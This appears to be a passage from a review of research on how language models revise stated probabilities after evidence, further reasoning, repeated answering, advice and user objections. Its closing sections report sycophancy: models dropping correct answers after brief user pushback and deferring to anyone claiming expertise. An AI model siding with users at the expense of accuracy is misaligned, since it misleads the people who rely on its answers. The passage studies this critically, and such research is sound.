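Models do less well when they also have to work out how the evidence relates to the claim. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. With at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors when they reasoned first. With five features, they made errors, mostly in the probabilities rather than in the decisions based on them. Some of these errors may come from different but reasonable assumptions.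 The prompt did not explain how the features determined the outcome, and the models scored better when judged by a different rule that fitted the same records.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When asked related questions in separate conversations, most models broke most of the consistency rules tested more than half the time. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10% of cases. So if a researcher running an experiment on argument asks for the second probability in a fresh conversation, it may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

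### Confirming, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Outside such puzzles, nobody tells the model how strong the evidence is. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o along with explanations that were correct, false, incomplete or irrelevant. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | Stated | Right | Gap (points) |
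|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | +19.5 |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% | +7.1 |
| About half of the correct explanation | 94.8% | 82.0% | +12.8 |
| Correct explanation plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | +7.2 |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% | +20.0 |
| Explanation of a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% | +16.1 |
| Correct answer, reached by luck or guesswork | 90.2% | 88.0% | +2.2 |

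Correct explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, as they should. The gap between the two narrowed mainly because accuracy rose by 18 points, while the stated probability could rise by at most 7.5. False explanations lowered both by about five points, so the model was just as overconfident as before. An explanation of a different question lowered the stated probability by six points, though it should have made no difference.

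GPT-4o was best calibrated when given explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork. It mostly adopted the answer but was slightly less confident than it had been without any evidence, and this happened to bring its confidence close to its accuracy.

After GPT-3.5 read false working for school maths problems, its average stated probability rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

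Kim and colleagues conclude that models follow Bayesian principles when evidence confirms their answer, but not reliably when it conflicts with their answer. The second conclusion has weaker support than it seems to, because the stated probability applies to the model's current answer. If GPT-3.5 accepted the false working and switched to the answer that working led to, its probability for its original answer may have fallen a lot. The maths result therefore shows that the model trusted bad evidence, but doesn't show that it failed to revise.

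Models can follow bad evidence even when they recognise that it is bad. In one set of logic problems, Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer in view. Even when models correctly rejected the answer as invalid, they gave it as their own solution 93% to 100% of the time.

Jhang keeps the claim fixed, which avoids the problem of changing answers. Each test takes a claim about an everyday scene and adds one sentence that makes it more or less likely. All 15 model configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, introducing the added sentence with "someone said" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points.

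Hearsay can be false, so it is reasonable for models to update less on it. But in several configurations the wording also caused more updates in the wrong direction, which would be justified only if the speaker were wrong more often than right. Jhang makes no claim about whether the updates were the right size, because the dataset records only the correct direction.

### Forecasts before and after news

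In *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared how models and people revise their forecasts. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a yes/no question from the forecasting website Metaculus and a news item. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave a probability before and after reading the news. The researchers then checked whether the direction of each model's revision (up, down or no change) matched that of the human forecasters.

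The models agreed with the human forecasters on whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all only 22% to 35% of the time. Random guessing would agree 33% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues instead asked the models for the direction directly, the best one reached 49%, so part of the problem is turning a judgment about direction into two consistent probabilities. Giving the two larger models all the news so far, instead of only the latest item, made them slightly worse.

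Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models' updates are too conservative, but their figures do not clearly show this. In the main test, the models often changed their forecasts when the human forecast had stayed the same, which is the opposite of conservative updating. The researchers rescaled the human forecasts, so that a rise from 50% to 70% counted as one from 50% to 62%, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of the changes. They compared the models with human forecasts rather than with what eventually happened, so a model that changed its forecast more than the crowd did could have been right to do so.

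### Weak evidence after strong

Order invariance is easier to test, because testing it requires no judgment about how strong the evidence is. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split the evidence in each trial into three rounds, and a model acting as the court decided after each round whether to convict. One version began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the other presented the same evidence in reverse order.

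Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. All six models also convicted more often when the strong evidence came first. Telling them to update by Bayes' rule did not remove the effect.

A fall in the stated probability of guilt can be correct, because the evidence ran from most to least favourable to conviction and some of the later statements may have pointed towards innocence. But even weak evidence of guilt should raise the probability. If strong evidence has taken it from 50% to 90%, a further statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should take it to 93%. A model that averages the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up would lower the probability.

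Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the models behave like people who discount later evidence when it conflicts with an early commitment. This could explain why starting with strong evidence leads to more convictions, but it fits poorly with the sharp fall, because a court that ignored late evidence would keep convicting.

A difference between the two orders after one round is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the model has seen different evidence in each. The difference shows how well the model distinguishes strong evidence from weak. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials after seeing the strongest evidence and in 22% after seeing the weakest. Llama 3.1 8B convicted in 47% and 31%, respectively.

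### Too small or too large?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that models updated less than Bayes' rule predicts. In one example, they measured the probability that a model completes "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen and with William Shakespeare, before and after adding a statement that the speaker prefers "social observers". They also measured the probability the model gave that phrase after each author's name. They could then apply Bayes' rule to the model's own likelihoods to calculate how far the odds between the two authors should move.

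The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes in log odds that Bayes' rule predicts and the changes a model actually makes, measured over 6,460 comparisons. It was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and across all the models it rose steadily with the logarithm of size. But a correlation can't show whether updates are large enough, since a model that made every update half the correct size could still score a perfect 1. The slope is a better measure of size. For each unit of change that Bayes' rule predicted, the ten models in the main results moved by only 0.30 to 0.48.

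These were token probabilities from models not trained as assistants, so the result may not apply to stated probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used stated probabilities and found that two language models gave lower probabilities than their own priors and likelihoods implied.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found the opposite error with real experimental results. They asked models for the probability of hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The models answered first without evidence and then with up to 16 results from related experiments. The researchers compared the size of each update with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true.

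Every model overreacted to new evidence. For each unit by which Qwen3-30B raised its stated log odds when it answered without reasoning, the actual log odds rose by only 0.13. This slope would be 1 if the updates were the right size, so they were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. The best slope, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to minimise its Brier score. Another trained version had the best Brier score of all but a slope of only 0.41, so good forecasts do not guarantee updates of the right size.

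Both studies report slopes below 1, which means the model moved too little in Imran and colleagues' study and too much in Igoe and colleagues' study. The interpretations differ because the first study measured how far the model moved for a given strength of evidence, while the second measured how far the truth moved for a given update.

Random variation lowers both slopes. If a model's probabilities vary at random, its updates will predict the truth only weakly, and it will appear to overreact. If the likelihoods that Imran and colleagues extracted depend partly on accidents of wording, they will predict the model's updates only weakly, and it will appear to underreact. Neither result necessarily means that a model gives all evidence too much or too little weight.

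In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what kind of hand its poker opponent held and compared its updates with a Bayesian calculation. The updates were three to six times too large. Their correlation with the strength of the evidence was only about 0.06, because the model changed its mind by roughly the same amount whatever its opponent did.

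Models can also give too little weight to what they believed before. Kawada and Kellis estimated this weight from token probabilities on arithmetic problems. The models' weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while a Bayesian reasoner's would be 1. In the example of Venice and Toronto, a weight of 0.4 means raising the starting odds of 7/3 to the power of 0.4 before multiplying by the likelihood ratio. The model would then fall to 26% after disagreement instead of 37%, and rise to only 85% after agreement instead of 90%. Its average would be 62% instead of the original 70%, which breaks the martingale rule. The model would seem to overreact to disagreement and underreact to agreement, although it judged the source's reliability correctly both times.

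The size of the error therefore depends on the evidence and on where the model started, and the studies do not support a general claim that models update too much or too little. They show more consistently that models often fail to match the size of an update to the strength of the evidence. In the biology experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works in the same way, and most gave too much to summaries across the whole genome. When untrained Qwen3 was given a supporting and a refuting result together, its odds differed by a factor of nearly six from those implied by adding its responses to each result alone.

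Dividing all of Qwen3's updates by eight would make them about the right size on average, but the model would still respond most strongly to the wrong results. More evidence can therefore make a model's probabilities worse, and *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that this often happened.

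## What further reasoning by the model alone does to its probabilities

When a model reasons without new information, its stated probability often changes little. When researchers do find a change, the probability tends to move further towards the side the model already favoured, although their method of measuring this has serious weaknesses. Contrary to the titles of several papers, longer reasoning does not reliably make models more overconfident.

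### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues test the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes, by fitting a straight line to many changes in probability:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon .$$

Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change during the step, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. Suppose three claims start at 20%, 50% and 80% and end at 14%, 50% and 86%. The changes are −6, 0 and +6 points, so the slope is 0.2. When the slope is positive, the model systematically tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which is called belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high probabilities tend to fall relative to low ones.

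If the probabilities of all three claims had risen by six points, the slope would have been zero, even though the rise would have been predictable. The intercept $\beta_0$ absorbs such a uniform shift, so a score of zero does not show that the martingale property holds.

He et al. tested models on forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments), and whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) and two models from DeepSeek (V3 and R1). They ran each model with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. The model either reasoned step by step on its own (chain of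 thought) or debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. The table averages the published slopes over the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

| Questions | Chain of thought: average slope | Positive | Debate: average slope | Positive | Debate slopes that were significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 | 0 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 | 4 |
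| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 | 11 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. He et al. report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper decisions. The average for paper decisions is higher than the one in the table, apparently because they averaged the absolute values of the slopes.

Each of these slopes applies to a single step, which in chain of thought is one paragraph, so even a small slope compounds over several steps. Two claims that start at 20% and 80% are 60 points apart. If the slope stayed at 0.037, five steps would widen that distance to 72 points. If it stayed at 0.103, they would widen it to 98 points, and the model would be close to certain about both claims.

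A third of these set-ups told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which raises the average slope. For forecasts, the mean slope was 0.062 with that prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt. For paper decisions, the same prompt had the opposite effect in some models, and all three negative slopes in the chain-of-thought results came from models given it. One possible reason is that one-sided reasoning pushed most papers towards the same verdict. Papers whose probabilities started near that verdict could not move much further towards it, which would make the slope negative however strongly the model tends to keep its initial probabilities.

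He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. This fits the forecasts, but for paper decisions the average slope was more than twice as high in debate as in chain-of-thought reasoning. The sizes of the slopes are also hard to compare, because a step in a debate is a whole speech. Debate slopes are much less precise too. GPT-4o's debate slope of 0.094 on r/ChangeMyView was not significant, whereas its chain-of-thought slope of 0.016 on forecasts was. Alternating speeches can also lower the slope. If the probability rises to 70% after every speech for one side and falls to 60% after every speech for the other, each high value is followed by a fall. A slope near zero may therefore reflect entrenchment offset by this alternation.

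### Is entrenchment bad for accuracy?

For forecasts, set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Always stating 50% would score 0.25. With chain of thought, the fitted line gives a score slightly better than that at a slope of zero and worse at a slope of 0.04, so even the least entrenched set-ups, those with slopes nearest zero, were hardly useful as forecasters.

He et al. call the relationship between a higher slope and worse forecasts causal, based on a comparison between set-ups that controls statistically for the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning. But a prompt that forbids any mention of the opposing view could easily worsen the forecast and raise the slope separately, and the controls only partly address this. They also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper decisions.

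In a result from the paper's appendix, however, probabilities on questions with known answers moved slightly closer to the truth on average during reasoning. A positive slope shows only that the change was predictable, and it can be part of such an improvement. If 86% of the claims that start at 80% are true, and 14% of those that start at 20%, the model in the example above was right to spread its probabilities out.

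### Whose probabilities did they measure?

A judge model, GPT-4o, gave the probabilities in this study, one for every step of the reasoning. Under the published instructions, it gave its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", including its view before the first step. The first "prior" in each chain is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question, even when Llama did the reasoning. A positive slope may show how the reasoning affects a reader who already leans one way. That matters to users, but it differs from a change in the reasoning model's own stated probability.

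The judge was instructed to base each number only on the text up to that point, but it received the whole chain at once, so later text could have influenced its earlier numbers. Suppose that priors vary across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that a step changes them in unpredictable directions with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the judge shifts each prior a fifth of the way towards the number that follows, the slope will be about +0.025, even if the reasoning is perfectly rational. The forecasting slopes without the instruction to entrench are close to this value.

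Random error in the judge's numbers has the opposite effect. If the judge happens to read a prior five points too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have moved back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of this bias. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

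$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true priors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error. With a standard deviation of 25 points for the priors and 5 for the error, this is −0.04. A true slope of 0.08 would then appear as about 0.04, so noise could be hiding half of the entrenchment in the forecasts.

He et al. checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people, whose numbers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of GPT-4o. It could still be due to hindsight, because the other readers did the same task. A better test would show the judge only the text so far and use a separate request for each step, or have the model state its own probability at every step.

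### Excess movement

Akke and colleagues found no entrenchment when they applied a corrected version of the slope to models planning experiments. The five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients or conditions in chemistry and biology problems. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results from an existing dataset. A judge model read the reasoning and assigned each option, such as a particular solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination.

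They also used a second test, the excess-movement statistic. Let $\pi_{t,v}$ be the probability of option $v$ at step $t$. Movement is the squared change, added up over the options, and uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$m_t=\sum_v(\pi_{t,v}-\pi_{t-1,v})^2, \qquad u_t=1-\sum_v \pi_{t,v}^2 .$$

Excess movement is average movement minus the average fall in uncertainty. It should be zero for a rational reasoner, whose expected new probability equals the old one. The expected squared change in each probability is then the expected square of the new probability minus the square of the old one. Summed over the options, this equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

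In the earlier example, the source is right 80% of the time, so a model that starts at 70% for Venice moves to 90% if the source agrees or 37% if it disagrees. Averaged over both replies, movement is 0.135 and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.420 to 0.285.

A model that goes from 70% to 40% and back, twice, has a movement of 0.72 and no fall in uncertainty, so its excess movement is positive, which is the pattern of overreaction. A model that climbs from 60% to 100% in four equal steps has a movement of 0.08, while its uncertainty falls by 0.48, so its excess movement is negative, as expected from entrenchment. A rational reasoner can follow either path by chance, so the statistic is informative only when averaged over many cases.

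Noise also inflates movement, so Akke and colleagues estimate the excess from successive changes and subtract it. For the slope, they replace the noisy prior with the reading from one step earlier, because the error in that earlier reading does not affect the measured change. They tested both corrections on a simulated rational reasoner with noisy readings, whose slope was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 afterwards.

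After correction, the language models still had positive excess movement and negative slopes in every round. The result was the same when the prompt described the options as cars, animals and trees, so that the model could not use its knowledge of chemistry. Probabilities moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. Probabilities inferred from the experiments each model chose agreed fairly well with the judge's readings (a correlation of 0.76).

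These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose models had no incoming data to overreact to. Models could entrench their beliefs when they have only their own reasoning and overreact when evidence arrives. The noise correction would, if anything, make the slopes in the earlier study larger. A negative slope can also result from a model rightly correcting an overconfident starting belief, so neither test alone shows that the models' final probabilities were worse.

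### Forecasts that are fixed before reasoning begins

Step-by-step changes matter less if the model has already settled on its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which the company Eternis trained to forecast events from news articles. They had the model answer each question ten times after reasoning freely and ten times without reasoning, by inserting an empty block where its reasoning would go.

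The model stated almost the same confidence with reasoning as without it. Its average confidence on each question with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average without reasoning, and neither was systematically higher. On two sets of news questions unlike those in training, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78. The model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the two news sets.

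Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test and by less elsewhere. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Often the right answer was not among the model's candidate answers. Because confidence did not change, reasoning can have reduced any overconfidence by at most about two percentage points.

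On two thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrated token probability on the leading candidate, which would suggest that the model had become more certain. The probabilities it stated showed no such change.

The result may not apply to other models. Training on forecasting questions could have taught this model to reach a forecast directly from the articles, and reasoning can't check an event that hasn't happened yet. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning mattered more when models answered trivia and exam questions. They interrupted the reasoning at several points and made the model give an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily during reasoning in reasoning models, but showed no clear trend in ordinary models and sometimes got worse.

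In one example, the answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model gives this answer at every interruption, but its confidence changes. It rises when the model recalls that Cleisthenes created the Council of 500, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects Pericles. This kind of checking seems to matter more for calibration than the amount of text. Calibration dropped significantly when the researchers removed such checks and changes of direction from the reasoning. Ordinary models became better calibrated when given examples of these checks and changes. Telling models to reason explicitly about their own confidence helped only a little.

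### Does longer reasoning raise confidence faster than accuracy?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that further reasoning worsens calibration, but their own figures show an improvement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions, with instructions that ranged from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. Across that range, accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and stated confidence from about 95% to 98%, so the overconfidence gap fell from 49 points to 24.5.

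The study's argument depends on its values for expected calibration error (ECE), which are 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with brief reasoning and 0.015 with the longest reasoning. These values can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, and a gap of 49 points means an ECE of at least 0.49. More than half of the replies in the study were also unusable, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to give a usable number.

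*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify scientists' confidence in a statement, rather than how well calibrated its own probabilities were. The model was given 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) removed, and asked to restore the label. Its reasoning limit ranged from zero to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and was back at 41.7% at the maximum.

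More reasoning made Gemini further overrate how sure scientists were, at least up to a few hundred tokens. Its average rating rose from 6% too high to 21% too high as the reasoning budget went from zero to 384 tokens. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the excess grew from 16% to 36%. Gemini never said how likely its own label was to be right, so the experiment doesn't show whether its stated confidence in its answers would have risen too. Web search raised accuracy to 88%, far more than any amount of reasoning did, although a search could have found the original reports with the labels still in place.

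Other studies also do not show a general rise in confidence with longer reasoning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions, where a model can be overconfident by stopping after it has found a few. Longer reasoning reduced this overconfidence. As tasks became more complex, models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident and missed more of the solutions. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the estimated effect of reasoning length on confidence was close to zero for most models, and it was positive for some and negative for others.

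Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved calibration on expert science questions but not on obscure facts. Longer reasoning seems to help when the model can work out the answer that way. When the model doesn't know a fact, reasoning about it mostly produces more text in support of a guess.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

Rereading its own answer can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked models that answer questions about images to reason and answer again several times, with all their earlier replies kept in context. After a single round, the token probability of the answer rose almost to 1, but accuracy did not improve. In a separate analysis, the more often the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer, the higher that answer's token probability tended to be, even when the answer was wrong.

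Repeated answering has a different effect when the model does not reason between answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a long sequence of answers to one multiple-choice question, under a prompt that allowed the answers to vary. The average token probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation, and suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty.

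The settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On commonsense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly, but only 50% when its answer came from the frequencies in these sequences. Starting each sequence with five answers sampled in the ordinary way reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Compared with asking directly, the seeded sequences improved calibration on a set of academic questions, lowering ECE from 0.246 to 0.128, but worsened it on the commonsense ones, raising ECE from 0.107 to 0.197.

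## How models respond to being contradicted or advised

Models tend to lower their confidence too far when someone disagrees with them, but they also become too confident in an answer when they can see that they gave it. These errors have opposite effects in an ordinary conversation, so some models change their answers too rarely and others change them too readily.

### An adviser of stated accuracy

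Kumaran and colleagues measured both errors with their questions about the latitude of towns. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model chooses between two latitudes. The wrong one is 50% above or below the right one, and Google's Gemma 3 12B gets about 76% of these questions right.
2. The researchers ask the question again in a new prompt, which contains either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.
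3. The same prompt describes a second model that is right on a stated share of such questions, from 50% to 100%. This adviser agrees with the first answer or gives the other one, or its answer also appears as "xx".
4. The model gives a final answer. The researchers compare its probability for the option it chose first, before and after the advice.

Writing "xx" makes the model answer without any memory of its first choice, which would be impossible with human volunteers.

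The researchers took these probabilities from the model's token probabilities for the letters a and b, not from numbers it stated. The token probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them to fit the model's accuracy on 40,000 other questions. A raw 99% became about 80%. The adviser gives only an answer and a success rate, with no argument. The experiment shows how a model responds to an opinion, but not how it responds to arguments or what probability it would state.

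Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice, in 39.2% of those cases. When the answer was hidden, Gemma changed it 85.0% of the time after opposing advice and almost never after agreeing advice. The averages imply that Gemma also changed about 12% of its hidden answers when it received no advice. Those changes come from randomness in the output and small differences between the prompts.

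The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability an ideal observer would reach from Gemma's first probability and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's average final probability was above or below the ideal observer's.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

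"Overconfident" here means more confident than the ideal observer, not more confident than the share of right answers would justify. The fictitious adviser agreed or disagreed regardless of the truth, so scoring the final answers against outcomes would be a poor measure of how well Gemma used the advice.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

Gemma's confidence was 21 points too high when the prompt included Gemma's own answer and no advice, although this added no new information about the town. Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations.

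Gemma was still reading the question, not simply copying the answer in front of it. When asked which of two numbers was even, it changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of cases where the wrong number was shown as its own answer, compared with 8.8% where its real answer was shown.

The researchers also tested whether Gemma sticks to an answer it can see because text in the prompt outweighs what it remembers from training. They invented cities and put all 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were in the text. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%, against 33.2% when it was hidden).

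The effect disappeared only when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of displayed answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The effect therefore seems to depend on the answer being Gemma's own. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have reduced the influence of the displayed answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found the same preference in six recent open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from the user. This is the closest thing to a replication on newer models, but it did not repeat the experiment with advice.

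### Too much weight on disagreement

Suppose Gemma gives its first answer a probability of 75%, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 56%, so Gemma should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's changes in probability after disagreement were about 2.6 times the correct size. A change that large would lower the probability to 27%, and Gemma would switch answers.

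The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show the same error. A rational reasoner switches when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so it should follow an adviser with 60% accuracy only when its confidence is below 60%. Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 92%. The threshold was 96% for an adviser with 70% accuracy, and 77% for one with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss.

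Kumaran and colleagues describe this as hypersensitivity to contradiction, because changes after agreement were only 1.1 times the correct size. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model has much less room to overreact to agreement than to disagreement. A model that starts at 75% can rise by at most 25 points, and agreement from an adviser with 90% accuracy justifies 21 of them. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its input did not show that the adviser had disagreed, so it may simply have given the advice too much weight.

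The researchers ran the same test on other models. For GPT-4o, they made the questions harder to keep its accuracy near 78%.

| Distance from ideal observer (points) | No advice, hidden | No advice, shown | Disagrees, hidden | Disagrees, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

The last column is the closest to an ordinary chat, where the model can see its earlier answer. Two large errors cancel in Gemma 3 27B, which makes it look almost perfectly rational there. They don't cancel in GPT-4o, which gave up its answer in 84% of cases even when that answer was visible. GPT-4o was also 15 points too low when it received no advice and its answer was hidden, so disagreement may account for only about half of its 31-point shortfall.

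OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, behaved more like Gemma. After disagreement, it changed 36% of its answers when it could see them and 82% when they were hidden. The researchers could not read its token probabilities. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and both errors may have grown or shrunk since.

The pattern also appears outside geography. The researchers fitted a formula to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether it could see its initial answer. The same formula predicted its behaviour on maths problems well.

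### When a user objects

A user who writes "I don't think that's right" doesn't indicate how often their objections are valid, so there is no single correct response. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models frequently abandon a correct answer after a brief challenge, but the user may also be pointing out a real flaw. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sides with the user at the expense of accuracy.

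*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models were more likely to change an answer if they started with low confidence in it. The paper put models through several rounds of persuasion and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 each time. For answers that the models eventually gave up, average confidence started at 4.2 and fell in every round until the answer changed. For answers that they kept to the end, confidence stayed high throughout.

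In the same experiment, asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Asking for a number in every round may therefore cause some of the changes of mind that a study records.

Models also respond differently depending on who objects. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), four models received conflicting advice from a person and from another language model. On two sets of yes/no questions, they changed their answers about 7% of the time when the person was described as an expert and 4% when the person was described as a friend. Across three sets, 81% to 95% of the changes went towards the expert, but only 28% to 40% went towards the friend. Ranking an expert above a friend is reasonable, but the only evidence of expertise was the word in the prompt, and any user can claim to be an expert.

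Sycophancy does not necessarily damage a model's other probabilities. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training a model to be sycophantic raised the ECE of its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

### Separating sycophancy from a reasonable response

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be reasoning well. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate such reasoning from sycophancy. They asked six models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. One version of each question gave only the evidence, another added that a named stranger believed the outcome would happen, and a third attributed that belief to the user with the words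 "I believe". If a model moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the stranger's, the researchers counted the extra movement as sycophancy.

By this measure, models differ in whether they defer to the user in particular or to anyone who holds a belief. For a claim that starts at 50%, the average shift would take GPT-4o mini to about 60% if the user believes it and 58% if a stranger does. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B would go to about 76% for the user and hardly move for a stranger. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, to about 54% for the user and 52% for a stranger. The size of these shifts depends on the method. Llama's was less than half as large when the researchers sampled five probabilities per question.

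The comparison assumes that a user knows no more than a stranger. This seems fair for the questions in this study, but it is doubtful when the question is about the user's own life or work.

Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to check whether users' opinions made the models less rational. From each model's stated prior and likelihoods, they calculated the probability it should give after seeing the evidence. The probabilities the models gave were typically about 30 percentage points away from this value with or without the user's opinion, so the opinions did not cause most of the inconsistency.

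The researchers report that sycophancy increases this error when a model had already moved too far, and often reduces it when the model had moved too little. The first result was guaranteed, because they selected cases in which the probability was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. The calculation also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gave it reasonable weight would be scored as less rational.

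Jhang compared how models respond to information presented as a learned fact and as hearsay. In the newer commercial models, the wording made the most difference when the information counted against a claim. Such a sentence lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's probability by 25 points when presented as a learned fact and by 16 when presented as hearsay. A supporting sentence raised it by 26 points as a learned fact and 23 as hearsay. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern, but in OLMo-2, a small open model, only supporting sentences had less effect as hearsay.

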